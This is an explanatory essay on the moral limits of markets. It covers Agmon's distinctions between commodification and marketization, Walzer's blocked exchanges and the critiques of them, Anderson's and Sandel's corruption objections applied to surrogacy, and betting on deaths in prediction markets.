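# Commodification, blocked exchanges and the moral limits of markets

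## What it means to buy, sell or price a good

A commodity is a good that people buy and sell, and that they treat as replaceable by anything else of equal price. To commodify a good is to make it a commodity. Most things in a modern economy are commodities, and few people object. The disputes are about a few exceptions, which change over time and include votes, kidneys, babies, sex and military service. Some people hold that selling these goods damages the goods or wrongs somebody, even when buyer and seller both want the deal. Others think these objections are mostly prejudice. Philosophers have written about the question at length since the 1980s, usually under the name "the moral limits of markets".

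A good can become a commodity when sellers offer it for money or when people come to value it in market terms. The definition in *The Routledge Handbook of Commodification* covers both. The two often occur together, but a family that asks a jeweller to value their grandmother's ring for insurance has put a price on it without intending to sell it. Whether pricing the ring does any harm is a separate question from whether selling it would.

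Writers on the subject have not always been clear about what they oppose. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron on people's unease about a world in which everything is for sale, has a money price and passes through the marketplace. A person could hold any one of these three complaints without the others.

### Four things that can happen to a place in a queue

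The US Supreme Court hears its cases in public, but it has few seats, so a line forms on the pavement before the building opens. For a famous case people camp overnight. Agmon's taxonomy distinguishes four things that can happen to a good such as a place in that line:

- Alienation: the person in line lets somebody else have the place. Agmon uses the word for any transfer from one person to another, paid or free, and sets the Marxist sense aside.
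- Commodification: the person gives up the place in return for something, whether $50 or a lift home. Agmon's use of the word is narrower than the usual one, since it covers buying, selling and barter but not merely thinking of a thing in terms of its price.
- Marketization: many buyers and sellers trade places through a standing institution, say an app, and the price moves with supply and demand.
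- Privatization: the Court hands the running of the line to a private company. The company need not sell anything. It could seat people strictly in order of arrival.

Actual rules about queues prohibit different items on this list. The U.S. Supreme Court has a separate line for members of its bar, the lawyers admitted to practise there, and in October 2015, as SCOTUSblog reported, it banned "line standers" from that line. Only lawyers who intend to hear the argument may wait in it. A friend who holds a place for free breaks this rule just as a hired stranger does, so the rule prohibits transferring a place, whether or not anyone is paid. The Court only asks members of the public, in its *Courtroom Seating*, not to hold a space for anyone who has not yet arrived. People commonly ignore this request, and some pay professionals to stand in line for them.

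The New York State Assembly's *Restaurant reservation anti-piracy act* (2024) targets the organised market in restaurant reservations. It bars websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without the restaurant's written agreement, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, accruing daily. As Weiss (2025) pointed out in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*, the law does not ban the sale or resale of reservations as such. Restaurants and the booking sites they authorise may charge what they like, and the law does not stop a diner from selling a table to a colleague for cash. When New Jersey's legislature passed a similar bill, one restaurateur told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "people shouldn't be making money off of someone else's restaurant". This objection concerns who collects the money, so it would not apply to a restaurant that auctioned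 its own tables.

The British driving test is the most instructive of these cases because the state itself is a seller. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) charges £62 for a weekday test and £75 at other times (About Manchester, *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*, 2026). Tests have been scarce since the pandemic, and resellers used bots to grab slots and sell them for more than £200 (Cochrane, *You now have to book your own driving test*, 2026). Since 12 May 2026, only learners themselves may book. The agency has suspended 1,178 driving licence numbers from online booking (DVSA, *New driving test booking rules*). Two learners may still swap slots if they ring the agency together (DVSA, *Get ready for the changes to the driving test booking rules*, 2026).

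So a learner may buy a driving test slot from the state at a fixed price and may swap it for another learner's slot, but may not resell it at whatever price a buyer will pay. People who defend these rules object to letting resale prices decide who gets tested first. They can't think a driving test is too precious to sell, since the rules let the state sell it. The exception for swaps also fits a remark of Agmon's about barter. Money measures a good in the same unit as everything else on sale, while a swap compares it only with the thing received in return, which some people may find easier to accept.

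### Why an objection to one need not apply to the others

Agmon imagines a government that buys kidneys at a fixed price from people who wish to sell, and supplies them at a fixed price to patients according to need. Kidneys are bought and sold under this scheme, but there is no market, because nobody bids or competes and richer patients have no advantage. A critic who worries that the rich would exploit the poor may have no objection to the scheme, provided it really does protect the sellers, but a critic who thinks that paying for a body part treats a person as a mere means will still object. Both would condemn an open market in kidneys, and their different responses to the government scheme show that they would do so for different reasons.

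A ban on selling a good may follow from a ban on transferring it at all. Citizens, for example, may not give their votes to someone else. If that rule is right, the ban on selling votes needs no separate objection to payment. Kidneys are different, since most people admire donors who give one away. Anyone who opposes selling kidneys but not donating them has to explain why payment makes a moral difference.

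The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin thought there were few goods that people may sell but not give away. Agmon gives judges and soldiers as examples. A judge takes a salary for judging, and the parties often pay court fees, but she may not hear cases as a favour for whomever she pleases. The example depends on counting a salary as a sale. Someone who thinks of a sale as open to any buyer could answer that a judge with only one lawful paymaster is not selling much. Even so, the example shows that a society can let people take payment for a service without letting them choose who receives it.

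Privatization is equally distinct from the rest. A state can own all the hospitals and let patients choose among them with vouchers, or it can leave the hospitals privately owned and require them by law to treat people according to need. Someone who cares only that the sick get treated won't mind who owns the hospitals. But some functions may be public by nature. Agmon cites the legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, who argue that punishment is partly a community's condemnation of a crime, and that a private prison cannot deliver that condemnation. If they are right, the same objection would apply to a charity that ran a prison at its own expense.

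These distinctions matter when people move from "this is wrong" to "this should be illegal". Agmon's example is Hanna, a social worker who sees nothing wrong in principle with paying to adopt a baby, but thinks it wrong for supply and demand to determine what a baby is worth. She also believes that no regulation could stop paid adoption from growing into a market, so she favours a complete ban. Her case for the ban combines a moral objection to market pricing with a practical judgement about regulation. *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate* (2017) points out, though, that even if every transaction in a market were bad, it would not follow that the law should prohibit the market, because that depends on what would happen without it.

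Agmon concedes that the border between commodification and marketization is blurred, and the grey area may well be large. Somebody who buys a shirt to resell it at a profit, for example, is already counting on a market in shirts. Agmon replies that even a rough distinction is better than none for legislators, who cannot simply outlaw "objectification" or "inequality" and have to limit something in particular.

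### Market price, shadow price, exchange rate

The word "price" has at least three meanings. One is the market price, which is what buyers pay for a good. For example, buyers pay £62 for a driving test from the agency, or more than £200 from a reseller.

A shadow price is a value that somebody assigns to a good in a calculation, whether or not anyone ever sells it. Suppose an official is deciding whether to hire more examiners, and counts each month off a learner's wait as a benefit worth £40. No learner pays £40 and no one receives it. The figure exists so that the official can add up waiting time and salaries in one column. (Economists have several methods for arriving at such figures.)

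An agent's exchange rate between two goods is the amount of one that would exactly make up for losing a unit of the other. A learner driver might be equally content to take the test now or to wait an extra month and get three free lessons. That learner's exchange rate is three lessons per month of waiting. Another learner, whose job offer depends on getting the licence, might want thirty. The rate is a fact about the person rather than the test, and it requires neither money nor any intention to trade.

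Philosophers draw a related distinction between comparing goods and measuring them. Two goods are comparable if one is better than the other or they are equally good. They are commensurable, in the philosopher Ruth Chang's definition, if some common unit measures both. Critics of markets seldom deny that people can compare an heirloom with a car, as Agmon notes, but they object to measuring both in a common unit. Chang gives the example of a parent for whom children and beach holidays contribute to a good life in the same units, so that losing a child differs from missing a holiday only in degree. An exchange rate falls between comparison and measurement, because it needs no unit such as money but still gives the amount of one good that replaces another.

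### What money cannot buy and what it should not

The political philosopher Michael Sandel begins *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (Sandel, 2013) by distinguishing the claim that money can't buy friendship from the claim that it shouldn't buy kidneys. A hired friend is not a friend, so the attempt to buy friendship fails. A bought kidney, given a good match, works as well as a donated one, so if buying it is wrong, it must be for some reason other than that the purchase fails.

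Whether a good survives being sold seems to depend on whether it consists partly in somebody's reasons. A friend's company counts as friendship because of why the friend is there, and payment gives the friend a different reason. A kidney, by contrast, filters blood whatever the donor's reasons were. Prizes are like friendship in this respect. In a lecture published as *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* (Sandel and Hoffmann, 2005), Sandel observes that a winner could sell the trophy but not the honour, which would vanish once people learned of the sale.

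The same lecture has some cases in between. A company in Tianjin, China, would apologise to an estranged lover or business partner on a client's behalf for a fee, and this was perhaps still an apology to a small degree. Universities give honorary degrees to large donors, and these pass as honours as long as the citation is worded in terms of public service rather than the ten million dollars given for the library. Sandel takes such cases as a hint that the two claims are connected, since payment that does not destroy a good may still degrade it.

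If money cannot buy a good, or can buy only a poorer version of it, that is a useful hint, but it does not show that selling the good is wrong. A bought apology is a poorer apology, so the buyer has a reason to apologise in person, but the law has no reason yet to close the company that sold it. The hint does not even apply to kidneys, because a kidney is no worse for being bought. Sandel accepts that the moral case against a sale needs other grounds, and he gives two. The fairness objection is that poverty, ignorance or unequal power lies behind the sale. The corruption objection is that the sale degrades the good, or treats it in a lower way than it deserves, even if the terms are fair. A seat at a Supreme Court hearing also offers just as good a view if someone else stood in line for it, so any complaint about line standers has to be about fairness or corruption.

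### What ordinary markets do well

Anyone who argues for blocking a sale has to consider what would be lost. Satz (2010), in *What Do Markets Do?*, begins by insisting that a market requires more than an exchange between two people, because there must be enough exchanges for prices to form and for people to adjust to them. Suppose frost kills a coffee harvest. The price rises, some drinkers switch to tea, and growers on another continent plant more, though few of them have heard about the frost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the argument that a price conveys, in a single number, knowledge that no planner could collect. Prices also give people a reason to act on that knowledge, since whoever supplies the missing coffee earns more.

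The driving test shows a drawback of fixed prices. Because the fee is £62 everywhere, it does not show which towns are short of examiners, and slots go to whoever clicks fastest. The reseller's £200 reflected the shortage, but it also reflected how much money the learner had, and no one can tell from a market price how much each contributed.

Another merit of markets is that they let people trade even when they disagree about what a good means. In Satz's example, the buyer and seller of a Bible may differ completely over its importance and how people should treat it, yet agree on a price without having to justify themselves to each other. In a society of many faiths and tastes, that is a real freedom. Satz adds an older freedom, which Adam Smith thought the most important effect of commerce. A worker who can leave for another employer depends less on the whim of any single master. Critics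 of particular markets often dislike the feature that makes the Bible sale possible, which is that a buyer with enough money gets the good whether the reason is devotion, medical need or a wish to provoke envy.

Economists also make a more formal case for markets. Under perfect competition, a market reaches a "Pareto optimal" state, in which nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less. This is a weak condition. Satz points out that a slave society can meet it, because freeing the slaves would leave their owners worse off. Real markets also need enforceable property rights, honest information, some trust and real competition to come close to the ideal.

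A sale can also harm third parties, and economists call such harms negative externalities. They usually count pollution but not distaste, so if I sell you a Bible, a bystander's hatred of the religion doesn't count. Satz agrees that some such distinction is needed, but economics doesn't supply it. Anyone who says that a sale of kidneys or votes harms no outsider has therefore already made a moral judgment about which harms count.

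### The main positions

Michael Walzer holds that different goods belong to different spheres of life, each with its own rule for distributing them, and that money should not buy goods outside its own sphere. Elizabeth Anderson and Sandel argue that selling a good can corrupt it by leading people to value it in the wrong way. Radin argues that people may give but not sell some things, because those things are too close to what makes someone a person. Satz focuses less on the meaning of the good than on whether the market leaves the people in it vulnerable, badly informed or gravely harmed. Karl Polanyi, writing in 1944, thought the more basic problem was treating labour, land and money as if someone had produced them for sale.

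Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue in *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (Cato Unbound, 2015) that no principled objection to markets succeeds, and that the interesting question is how to sell things, not which things to sell. The economist Alvin Roth treats other people's repugnance at a deal as a constraint to design markets around. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer doubts that money and intimacy belong to separate, hostile worlds, since families and lovers mix money with affection every day.

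## Walzer on separate spheres and blocked exchanges

*Spheres of Justice* (1983), by the political theorist Michael Walzer, covers everything a society has to share out, from citizenship and public office to holidays and hard work. Only one of its chapters is about money. Walzer was partly answering John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed two principles for distributing a short list of goods that people need whatever they want from life. Walzer thought no short list was enough, because different goods call for different rules. His objection to selling certain things comes from that view.

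### From the meaning of a good to a rule for sharing it

Walzer starts from the claim that people create goods and give them meanings together. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, recalls Walzer's example of bread, which may be food, the body of Christ, a sign of the Sabbath or something to offer a guest. Walzer adds that if the gods wanted the bread burned, nobody could say for certain that eating it was its main use.

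Walzer argues that anyone who understands what a good means to a group of people also understands how they should distribute it. If medical care exists to treat illness, it should go to the sick. Honours should go to those who deserve them, and offices to those who are qualified. He calls the area each rule governs a sphere. The rules differ between societies because goods mean different things in them. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983, cited two of its historical examples: the Greeks provided free public drama but did little for the poor, and medieval societies offered welfare for the soul but not for the body.

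For Walzer, injustice happens when people use their success in one sphere to take goods that belong to another. His principle is that nobody should receive one good merely because they hold another, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive. He gives the example of George Pullman, a maker of railway carriages who built a town around his factory and tried to govern the workers who lived there. Pullman had a right to the profits on his carriages, but selling them had not earned him any authority over a town.

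### Dominance, monopoly and two kinds of equality

Walzer calls a good dominant if having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. Dominance differs from monopoly, in which one person or group holds a good against all rivals. A few grandmasters may hold every important chess title, for example, but the titles bring them little outside chess. Money is dominant because it brings its owners a great deal outside the market. Knoll (2019) notes in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* that noble birth, education, divine grace and state power have all been dominant at some time.

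Egalitarians have usually attacked the monopoly of the dominant good, wanting everyone to have the same amount of it. Walzer calls this simple equality. He models it as a society where everything is for sale and all citizens have equal money. He expects this equality to collapse because people earn and spend differently, and only a state that kept redistributing money could restore it. A state that powerful would then be the thing most worth controlling. Richard Arneson objects to the model in *Against "Complex Equality"* (Arneson, 1990), arguing that people can favour equal incomes without wanting votes and jury verdicts to be for sale.

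Walzer's own ideal, complex equality, allows small monopolies but rules out dominance. If one citizen wins public office over another, the two are unequal in politics, but they are not unequal in general as long as the office does not also get the winner better medical care or better schools for their children.

### What blocking a conversion achieves

Suppose that Carla has made a fortune in paving and Denis drives a bus in the same town. Carla cheated nobody, and Walzer has no complaint about her bigger house or her boat. But she buys her daughter a place at a selective school, ahead of Denis's son, who did better in the entrance exam. She gives a large sum to the mayor's campaign and gets a seat on the planning board. When her paving work cracks a wall of Denis's house and he sues, she pays lawyers to drag out the case until his savings are gone.

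The town could block each of these conversions separately. If the school admits pupils by exam result, Denis's son gets the place. If the mayor has to appoint people who know about planning, Carla keeps her seat only if she does. If the town pays for Denis's lawyer, or limits what either side may spend, the judge can decide the case on the state of the wall. Carla remains far richer than Denis after all three reforms, but her money no longer gives her power over him or his son.

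Blocking the sale of one good may not stop money from securing it through another. Suppose the town stops selling seats on the planning board but goes on selling school places. Twenty years later Carla's daughter applies for a seat and is the best-qualified candidate because of the school her mother paid for. The board follows the proper rule for office, but Carla's money has still got her family the seat. Walzer concedes, as Reiner reports, that people convert one social good into another in "subtle and indirect" ways, which a ban on open purchases would miss.

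### The list of blocked exchanges

Walzer lists fourteen kinds of thing that Americans of his day kept off the market, at least officially. He does not sort them, but they fall into roughly five groups. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019) summarizes his chapter and covers most of them.

| Reason for blocking the sale | What money may not buy |
|---|---|
| Everyone should have it already, as a free person or a citizen | Human beings; freedom of speech, press, religion and assembly; rights to marry and have children; the right to leave the country |
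| Somebody has to exercise judgement for the public | Votes and officials' decisions; criminal justice; public offices |
| Citizens owe it to one another | Exemption from military service, jury duty and other shared work; basic services such as police protection and schooling |
| It depends on sincere regard or on merit | Prizes and honours; love and friendship; divine grace |
| The deal is harmful, or one side has no real choice | Criminal sales, such as murder, blackmail and some drugs; desperate exchanges |

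Vote selling is the clearest case of a blocked exchange. A voter who takes $50 for a vote gives up very little, since one vote hardly ever decides an election, but a buyer who collects enough votes gains control of the government. Each sale can therefore suit both parties while the sellers together lose far more than they received. Walzer objects that the buyer has turned money into political power, though being rich gives nobody a better claim to rule. The ban on bribing officials has the same basis, because a bribe buys political power from people already in office.

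That does not fully explain the rule about votes, however. Citizens may not give their votes away either, and a gift converts no money into anything. To rule out gifts, Walzer has to appeal directly to the meaning of a vote as a citizen's own share in governing. Dworkin pointed out in his review in The New York Review of Books that wealth influences American politics mainly by buying television time, which a ban on vote-selling does not prevent. People who want to limit campaign spending say that money should not buy office, and their opponents answer that such limits violate free speech and property rights. Both sides can agree that votes should not be sold without resolving their dispute about advertisements.

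Walzer's example for military service is the American Civil War draft of 1863. A drafted man could stay at home by sending a substitute or paying the government $300, which was more than most labourers could raise. New Yorkers rioted over the draft for several days that July. The payment let richer men out of a danger that citizens were supposed to share and left poorer men to face it, though it did not make anybody a worse soldier or degrade the army's work.

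Walzer calls trades of last resort "desperate exchanges." A worker with no other way to eat, for example, might agree to a fourteen-hour day in a dangerous mill. Laws on working hours, minimum wages and safety limit how far workers may underbid each other, though Walzer admits that people will always argue about what counts as desperate. This category fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. The same hour of work, with presumably the same meaning, is an ordinary commodity at one wage and a forbidden one at a lower wage. Only the seller's position has changed, so the objection is one of fairness. Debra Satz later made this kind of vulnerability central to her account of markets.

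Walzer would bar trade from some areas of life but leave most economic activity to the market. He regards a merchant who sells decent goods to willing customers as harmless. According to *Spheres of Justice #6*, he expects a more perfect market to produce smaller inequalities, because he blames gross inequalities mostly on status, organisational hierarchy and power.

### Does the list have one principle behind it?

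The philosopher Judith Andre, in *Blocked Exchanges: A Taxonomy*, objected that Walzer's list mixes things that cannot be sold with things that should not be sold. Love and divine grace, like friendship in Sandel's example, cannot be bought, so a law against buying them would have nothing to forbid. But people have bought votes, draft exemptions and human beings, so a ban on selling them needs a moral reason.

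Some of the freedoms on the list, such as freedom of speech, are different again because no private seller could supply them. A government could charge for speech only by first forbidding it and then selling permits, so the wrong would begin with the prohibition, before any sale. Andre's objection doesn't refute Walzer's theory of dominance, but it makes the list poor evidence for the theory, because a society may have several unrelated reasons for keeping those fourteen things off the market.

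In *Money and Complex Equality* (Waldron, 1995), Jeremy Waldron argued that Walzer misdescribes how money affects the meanings of goods, and that it is a mistake to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. A public hospital, for example, may treat every patient free, so "not for sale" describes the patient's position well enough. But the phrase is nearly useless for describing the hospital, which still pays its nurses and has to decide whether a new scanner is worth more than another ward.

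Waldron offered a different explanation of why some payments are wrong, and urged people to re-examine what goods mean to them. Walzer can partly agree, since he expects the boundaries between spheres to move over time. It is harder for him to say what standard people should use to re-examine a meaning if justice consists in following the meanings they already share.

### When people disagree about what a good means

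Dworkin pressed this question with the example of medicine. Walzer took tax-funded medical research, Medicare for the old and Medicaid for the poor as a sign that Americans think medical care should be distributed by need. He argued that as long as public money supported research and hospitals, the services they produced should be equally open to everyone. Dworkin answered that middle-class Americans had always bought much better care than the poor received, and that this was just as much a part of American practice. Even people who wanted some care for everyone disagreed about elective surgery and heart transplants. He said that if Americans disagreed this much, they had no shared meaning to consult.

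Dworkin suspected that Walzer tacitly assumed that a few spheres exist in advance and that a society must accept each of them whole. On that assumption, once Americans treated any medicine as a need, they would have to treat all of it that way. Walzer denied this in a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in July 1983. He wrote that some goods might well have mixed rules, and that his argument about medicine rested on American history and would not bind every society.

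Walzer also distinguished disagreements between cultures from disagreements within one. People from radically different cultures may not share meanings at all, and then they have to negotiate a political settlement. People within one culture can disagree about how to interpret meanings they share, as in the quarrel over racial quotas, where both sides accepted that jobs should have something to do with talent. Walzer compared the critic's task to that of Hercules, the ideal judge in Dworkin's own legal theory, who decides hard cases by finding the principles beneath a country's laws.

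Dworkin's rejoinder is the strongest part of the exchange. He set out three readings of the American record on medicine. Americans might believe in a market for medicine but have made some inconsistent exceptions, or believe in distribution by need but repeatedly fail to act on that belief, or believe in exactly the mixture they have. All three fit the facts fairly well. When several readings fit, Hercules chooses the one closest to what justice requires in the abstract, but Walzer cannot do this because he holds that justice depends on the society's own understandings. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly complained that Walzer gives no clear method for resolving such conflicts.

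Reiner recently defended Walzer on this point, arguing that the shared meaning lies deeper than opinions about insurance. Modern people care about health and long life, and few would choose Achilles' short and glorious life over a long and obscure one. Anyone who rejects Walzer's conclusion must therefore deny that commitment or show that selling medical care is compatible with it.

Selling medical care while helping those who cannot afford it does not look very difficult, since most societies already do this with food, which people need even more urgently. A shared wish to live long supports getting care to everybody, but it does not settle whether the rich may buy more, which is what Dworkin and Walzer were arguing about. Shared meanings give a firmer answer about votes, since few citizens defend selling them, but that answer is one nearly everyone already accepts.

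More generally, Dworkin objected to Walzer's view that a caste system may be just in a society whose traditions support it. Dworkin thought people should be able to ask whether any tradition is fair. Walzer replied that critics seldom need outside principles, because they can accuse a society of betraying its own, as when the wealthy buy offices that are supposed to go to the qualified. Such criticism works against hypocrisy, but it is much less useful to a low-caste worker whose neighbours sincerely believe in the system.

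### How equal is complex equality?

Arneson set aside the meanings of goods and asked whether Walzer's ideal was a form of equality. Even if every good were distributed by its proper rule, he said, the same people might come first in every sphere and the same people last, with enormous gaps between them. Walzer had predicted "many small inequalities" with different winners in different spheres, but Arneson found no argument for the prediction. The traits that bring success at school may also bring income, good health and influence. Walzer had considered this possibility in his book and replied that it would show that a society of equals was out of reach. But a society that distributes each good by its own rule has complex equality by definition. If Walzer calls that society unequal, Arneson pointed out, he must be using some ordinary measure of equality that he claims to have given up.

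Arneson also doubted that separate spheres prevent domination. Feudal custom approved of lords ruling over serfs. In a modern firm, the boss's authority can be severe even if it stops at the factory gate.

Arneson returned to the subject in *Pluralism, Justice, and Equality* (1995), a collection that Walzer edited with David Miller, and Walzer responded in the same volume. Knoll quotes Walzer as insisting that in "complex equality" "the adjective qualifies the noun, it doesn't replace it". Walzer wrote that people in a society with complex equality would be more equal than they are now on some measure, and that this equality would appear in a radical decline in the dominance of some people over others. Miller takes that measure to be equal status as citizens, while Knoll takes it to be equal freedom from domination. Knoll adds, however, that Walzer never explains what would stop officeholders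 from interfering arbitrarily in other people's lives, even if every good were distributed correctly.

This answers the charge that Walzer had changed the subject, since he now names something that people would have more equally, but it does not show that separating the spheres would produce that equality. For that he relies on what he elsewhere calls a "democratic wager" that human talents are too various for the same people to win everywhere. Even if he is wrong, blocking the conversions would still have given Denis's son his place at the school and a fair chance at the planning board. Arneson, though, regards the rule that the best places go to the best qualified as anti-egalitarian. He wanted people to start with equal shares, even if their own free choices later made those shares unequal, and Denis's son started with far less than Carla's daughter.

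## Anderson and Sandel on goods corrupted by sale

Walzer's main concern was who should receive each good. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how people should value goods, and argues that markets encourage the wrong way of valuing some of them. Michael Sandel, who acknowledges a large debt to her, made this idea the basis of his corruption objection. If they are right, some sales would be wrong even in a society without poverty.

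### Valuing things in different ways

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. The University at Buffalo course guide *The Commodification of Women* (2023) lists six of these ways: use, respect, aesthetic admiration, friendly appreciation, romantic intimacy and loving commitment. Someone who uses a thing treats it as a means to their own ends and would accept any replacement that serves those ends equally well. Someone who respects a colleague takes account of the colleague's own aims, even when they are inconvenient. Parents who love their child value that particular child and would not exchange them for a cleverer one.

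These ways of valuing cannot be ranked on a single scale. A farmer may have paid £80,000 for a tractor and nothing for an old dog that no longer works. He would trade in the tractor for a better model without regret, but he would not trade in the dog.

Anderson thinks market norms suit goods like tractors. Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets* lists the five norms she has in mind. Market dealings are impersonal, since a farmer buying a tractor and the dealer selling it need no relationship beyond the sale. They are egoistic, since each looks after his own interests. The benefits are exclusive, so the farmer can keep the tractor to himself. The dealer responds to what the farmer wants and can pay for, without asking whether he needs it. And an unhappy customer goes to another dealer rather than staying to argue, as a member of a club or town might.

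Anderson objects when people apply market norms to goods that call for respect or love. She does not oppose paying doctors, for example, but she worries about doctors who work for profit-making firms, which may press them to perform unnecessary procedures on patients who can pay and to give inferior care to those who cannot. A doctor's salary is compatible with respect for the patient as long as medical standards decide the treatment.

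In *What Money Can't Buy*, his Tanner Lectures at Oxford, Sandel (1998) tells a story about people who tried to express one kind of value in terms of another. In the 1970s St Anne's, then a women's college, did not allow men to stay overnight. Some of the older dons wanted to keep the rule on moral grounds but were embarrassed to say so. They argued instead that male guests would use up the hot water and wear out the mattresses. The reformers offered to charge each guest fifty pence a night, and the next day's headline in The Guardian was "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night". The fee addressed the costs the dons had cited but not their moral objection.

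### Paid surrogacy

Anderson's best-known application of her theory is "Is Women's Labor a Commodity?" (1990), an article about women paid to carry a child for others. She wrote it soon after the Baby M case, which Sandel describes in his lectures. Mary Beth Whitehead had agreed to conceive a child with William Stern's sperm and give the baby to him and his wife. Under such contracts, the mother typically received $10,000 and the broker $15,000. Whitehead changed her mind and fled to Florida with the baby. A lower court upheld the contract, but in 1988 the New Jersey Supreme Court struck it down as the sale of a child, or at least of a mother's right to her child. It gave Stern custody and Whitehead visiting rights.

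Anderson argues that surrogacy contracts treat both children and mothers as commodities. She holds that parents have rights over a child in trust, and that anyone who transfers those rights should do so for the child's benefit. A surrogacy contract transfers them because the adults wish it, as owners transfer property. She also thinks pregnancy rightly encourages an emotional bond with the child, but the contract requires the mother to repress any love she feels. Anderson therefore calls the mother's work "alienated labor". If the mother comes to see her pregnancy differently, the contract treats her as breaking a promise, even though she may be acting in the child's interest.

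Anderson also doubts whether the choice to become a surrogate is free. According to McKinnon in *Issues in Political Theory*, Anderson suspects that women make this choice partly from motives they have acquired in a society dominated by men. This doubt concerns consent, so it would no longer apply in a society where women and men were equal, but her claims about trust and love still would.

Debra Satz disputes much of this in *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor*, a chapter of her 2010 book, although she too finds paid surrogacy troubling. She points out that some women never bond with the child they are carrying, and that people once used ideas of "normal" maternal feeling to condemn married women who gave up their babies as unnatural and unmarried women who kept theirs as selfish. Panitch (2025), in *The Double Bind Revisited*, adds that paid surrogates consistently report deep satisfaction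 at having helped others to have a family. If a surrogate feels no parental love, she has none to repress, so Anderson can object in her case only by claiming that pregnancy ought to produce such love. That claim is much more contentious than the claim that it often does.

Satz also sees a dilemma for critics who accept abortion, since they must hold that a woman may end a pregnancy but may not sell the resulting child. This seems less of a problem, because few people find it paradoxical that a citizen may tear up a ballot paper but may not sell it.

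Satz replies that the buyers do not acquire full ownership of the child. They may not destroy or abandon the child, and the law binds them as it binds any other parents. That answers the charge that surrogacy turns a child into a mere possession, but Anderson's complaint was about how the adults acquire their rights. The law review article *Property Rights in Children* (2025) gives her some support on that point. It reports that almost all US states now permit people to assign parental rights by contract in some form, which it calls the sale of babies. It also describes parental rights in general as a kind of property, long accepted under a politer name. If so, Anderson has described the contracts correctly, but she is objecting to something much older than surrogacy, because ordinary parents also get their rights without anyone asking whether they are the best people to raise the child.

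### Sandel's two objections and how to tell them apart

Sandel's lectures distinguish two objections to selling certain goods, one from coercion and one from corruption. He later broadened the first and called it the fairness objection. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has agreed to the sale, but hunger left him little choice. Someone who objects for that reason has no complaint about kidney sales between people who are comfortably off, but anyone who thinks selling body parts is degrading will object to those sales too.

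A simple test is to imagine the same sale in a society with no poverty, ignorance or unequal power, and see whether any objection remains. Sandel applies this test to the American volunteer army. African Americans made up 30 percent of the army troops sent to the Gulf War, almost three times their share of the population, and the children of the richest families enlisted at a fifth of the national rate. Greater equality would answer the complaint that poverty drives people to enlist, but not Rousseau's objection that citizens who pay others to fight for them have already begun to lose their state.

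The distinction also matters in law. Canada bans commercial payments for surrogacy on the grounds that they exploit and commodify women. Fulfer (2020), in *A Partial Defense of the Non-Commercialization of Surrogacy*, finds that the evidence does not show enough exploitation to justify criminal penalties. Defenders of the ban then have to ask whether commodification alone can justify it.

Sandel thinks the corruption objection is the more fundamental of the two, and that arguments about consent miss what is worst about paid surrogacy. He compares surrogacy with the business run by Thomas Hicks, a doctor in rural Georgia who secretly sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. Hicks also performed illegal abortions, and sometimes persuaded a woman who had come for one to have the baby instead. Hicks found homes for children already on the way, whereas a surrogacy broker recruits women to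 become pregnant for money. Sandel considers the more deliberate arrangement worse. But planning has advantages for the child, whom somebody wanted before it was conceived. Hicks forged birth certificates, and one of the babies he sold had to search old records for her mother as an adult.

### Betting on a death

Wagers on deaths are a good case for the test because the person whose death is at stake is usually not a party to the deal. *Betting on Death* (Solman, 2012) recounts a 2012 interview in which Sandel imagined two people at a window who see a stranger walking unsteadily and bet on how long he will live. Solman immediately responded that this was creepy.

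In early 2026 people made such bets on a large scale. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Both offered contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. 404 Media's *Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has No Bottom* reported that traders spent $54 million on Kalshi's contract. According to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026), traders on Polymarket had wagered more than $115 million since mid-January. When US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, Polymarket's traders argued about when the attack happened, because their payout depended on whether he was "out" by 28 February.

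Amanda Fischer of the reform group Better Markets told NPR that such contracts were "a proxy for war or assassination" and created perverse incentives (Allyn, 2026). Other critics suspected insider trading. Oramas (2026), in *Kalshi Faces Backlash After $50M Market on Khamenei’s Death Sparks Rule Dispute*, reported that new accounts had made over $1.2 million on bets related to the strikes, and Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) described similar suspicions about ceasefire bets in April.

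Suppose instead that two equally rich and equally well-informed people bet $20 on whether a foreign leader will be alive in June. Neither has inside information, so neither is cheating the other. Neither can affect the outcome, so the bet creates no incentive to kill. That worry is about harm to a third party and is separate from both of Sandel's objections. But the bet still gives one of them a reason to hope that a particular person will die. In a talk covered by The Daily Princetonian (2013), Sandel called this a "rooting interest" and said that gravediggers do not have one. They profit from death, but their profit does not depend on who dies.

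Kalshi seems to have taken this complaint seriously. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the company settled the contract at the last price before Khamenei's death so that nobody would profit from the death itself. The rule only partly achieves this. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a leader leaves office alive by a certain date and nothing if he stays, and it is trading at 40 cents when he dies. The holder receives 40 cents, which is no more than the contract was worth before the death, but 40 cents more than the holder would have received if the leader had lived and stayed in office.

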